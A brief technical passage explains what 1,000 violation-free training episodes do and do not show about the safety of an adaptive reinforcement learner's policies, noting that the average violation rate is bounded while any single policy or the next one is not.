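After 1,000 training episodes without a violation, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the average probability of a violation in those episodes was below 0.3%, even if the learner used earlier results to choose each policy. One of those policies may still have had a 50% chance of exceeding the budget, and the record puts no upper bound on the risk of the next policy the learner tries.
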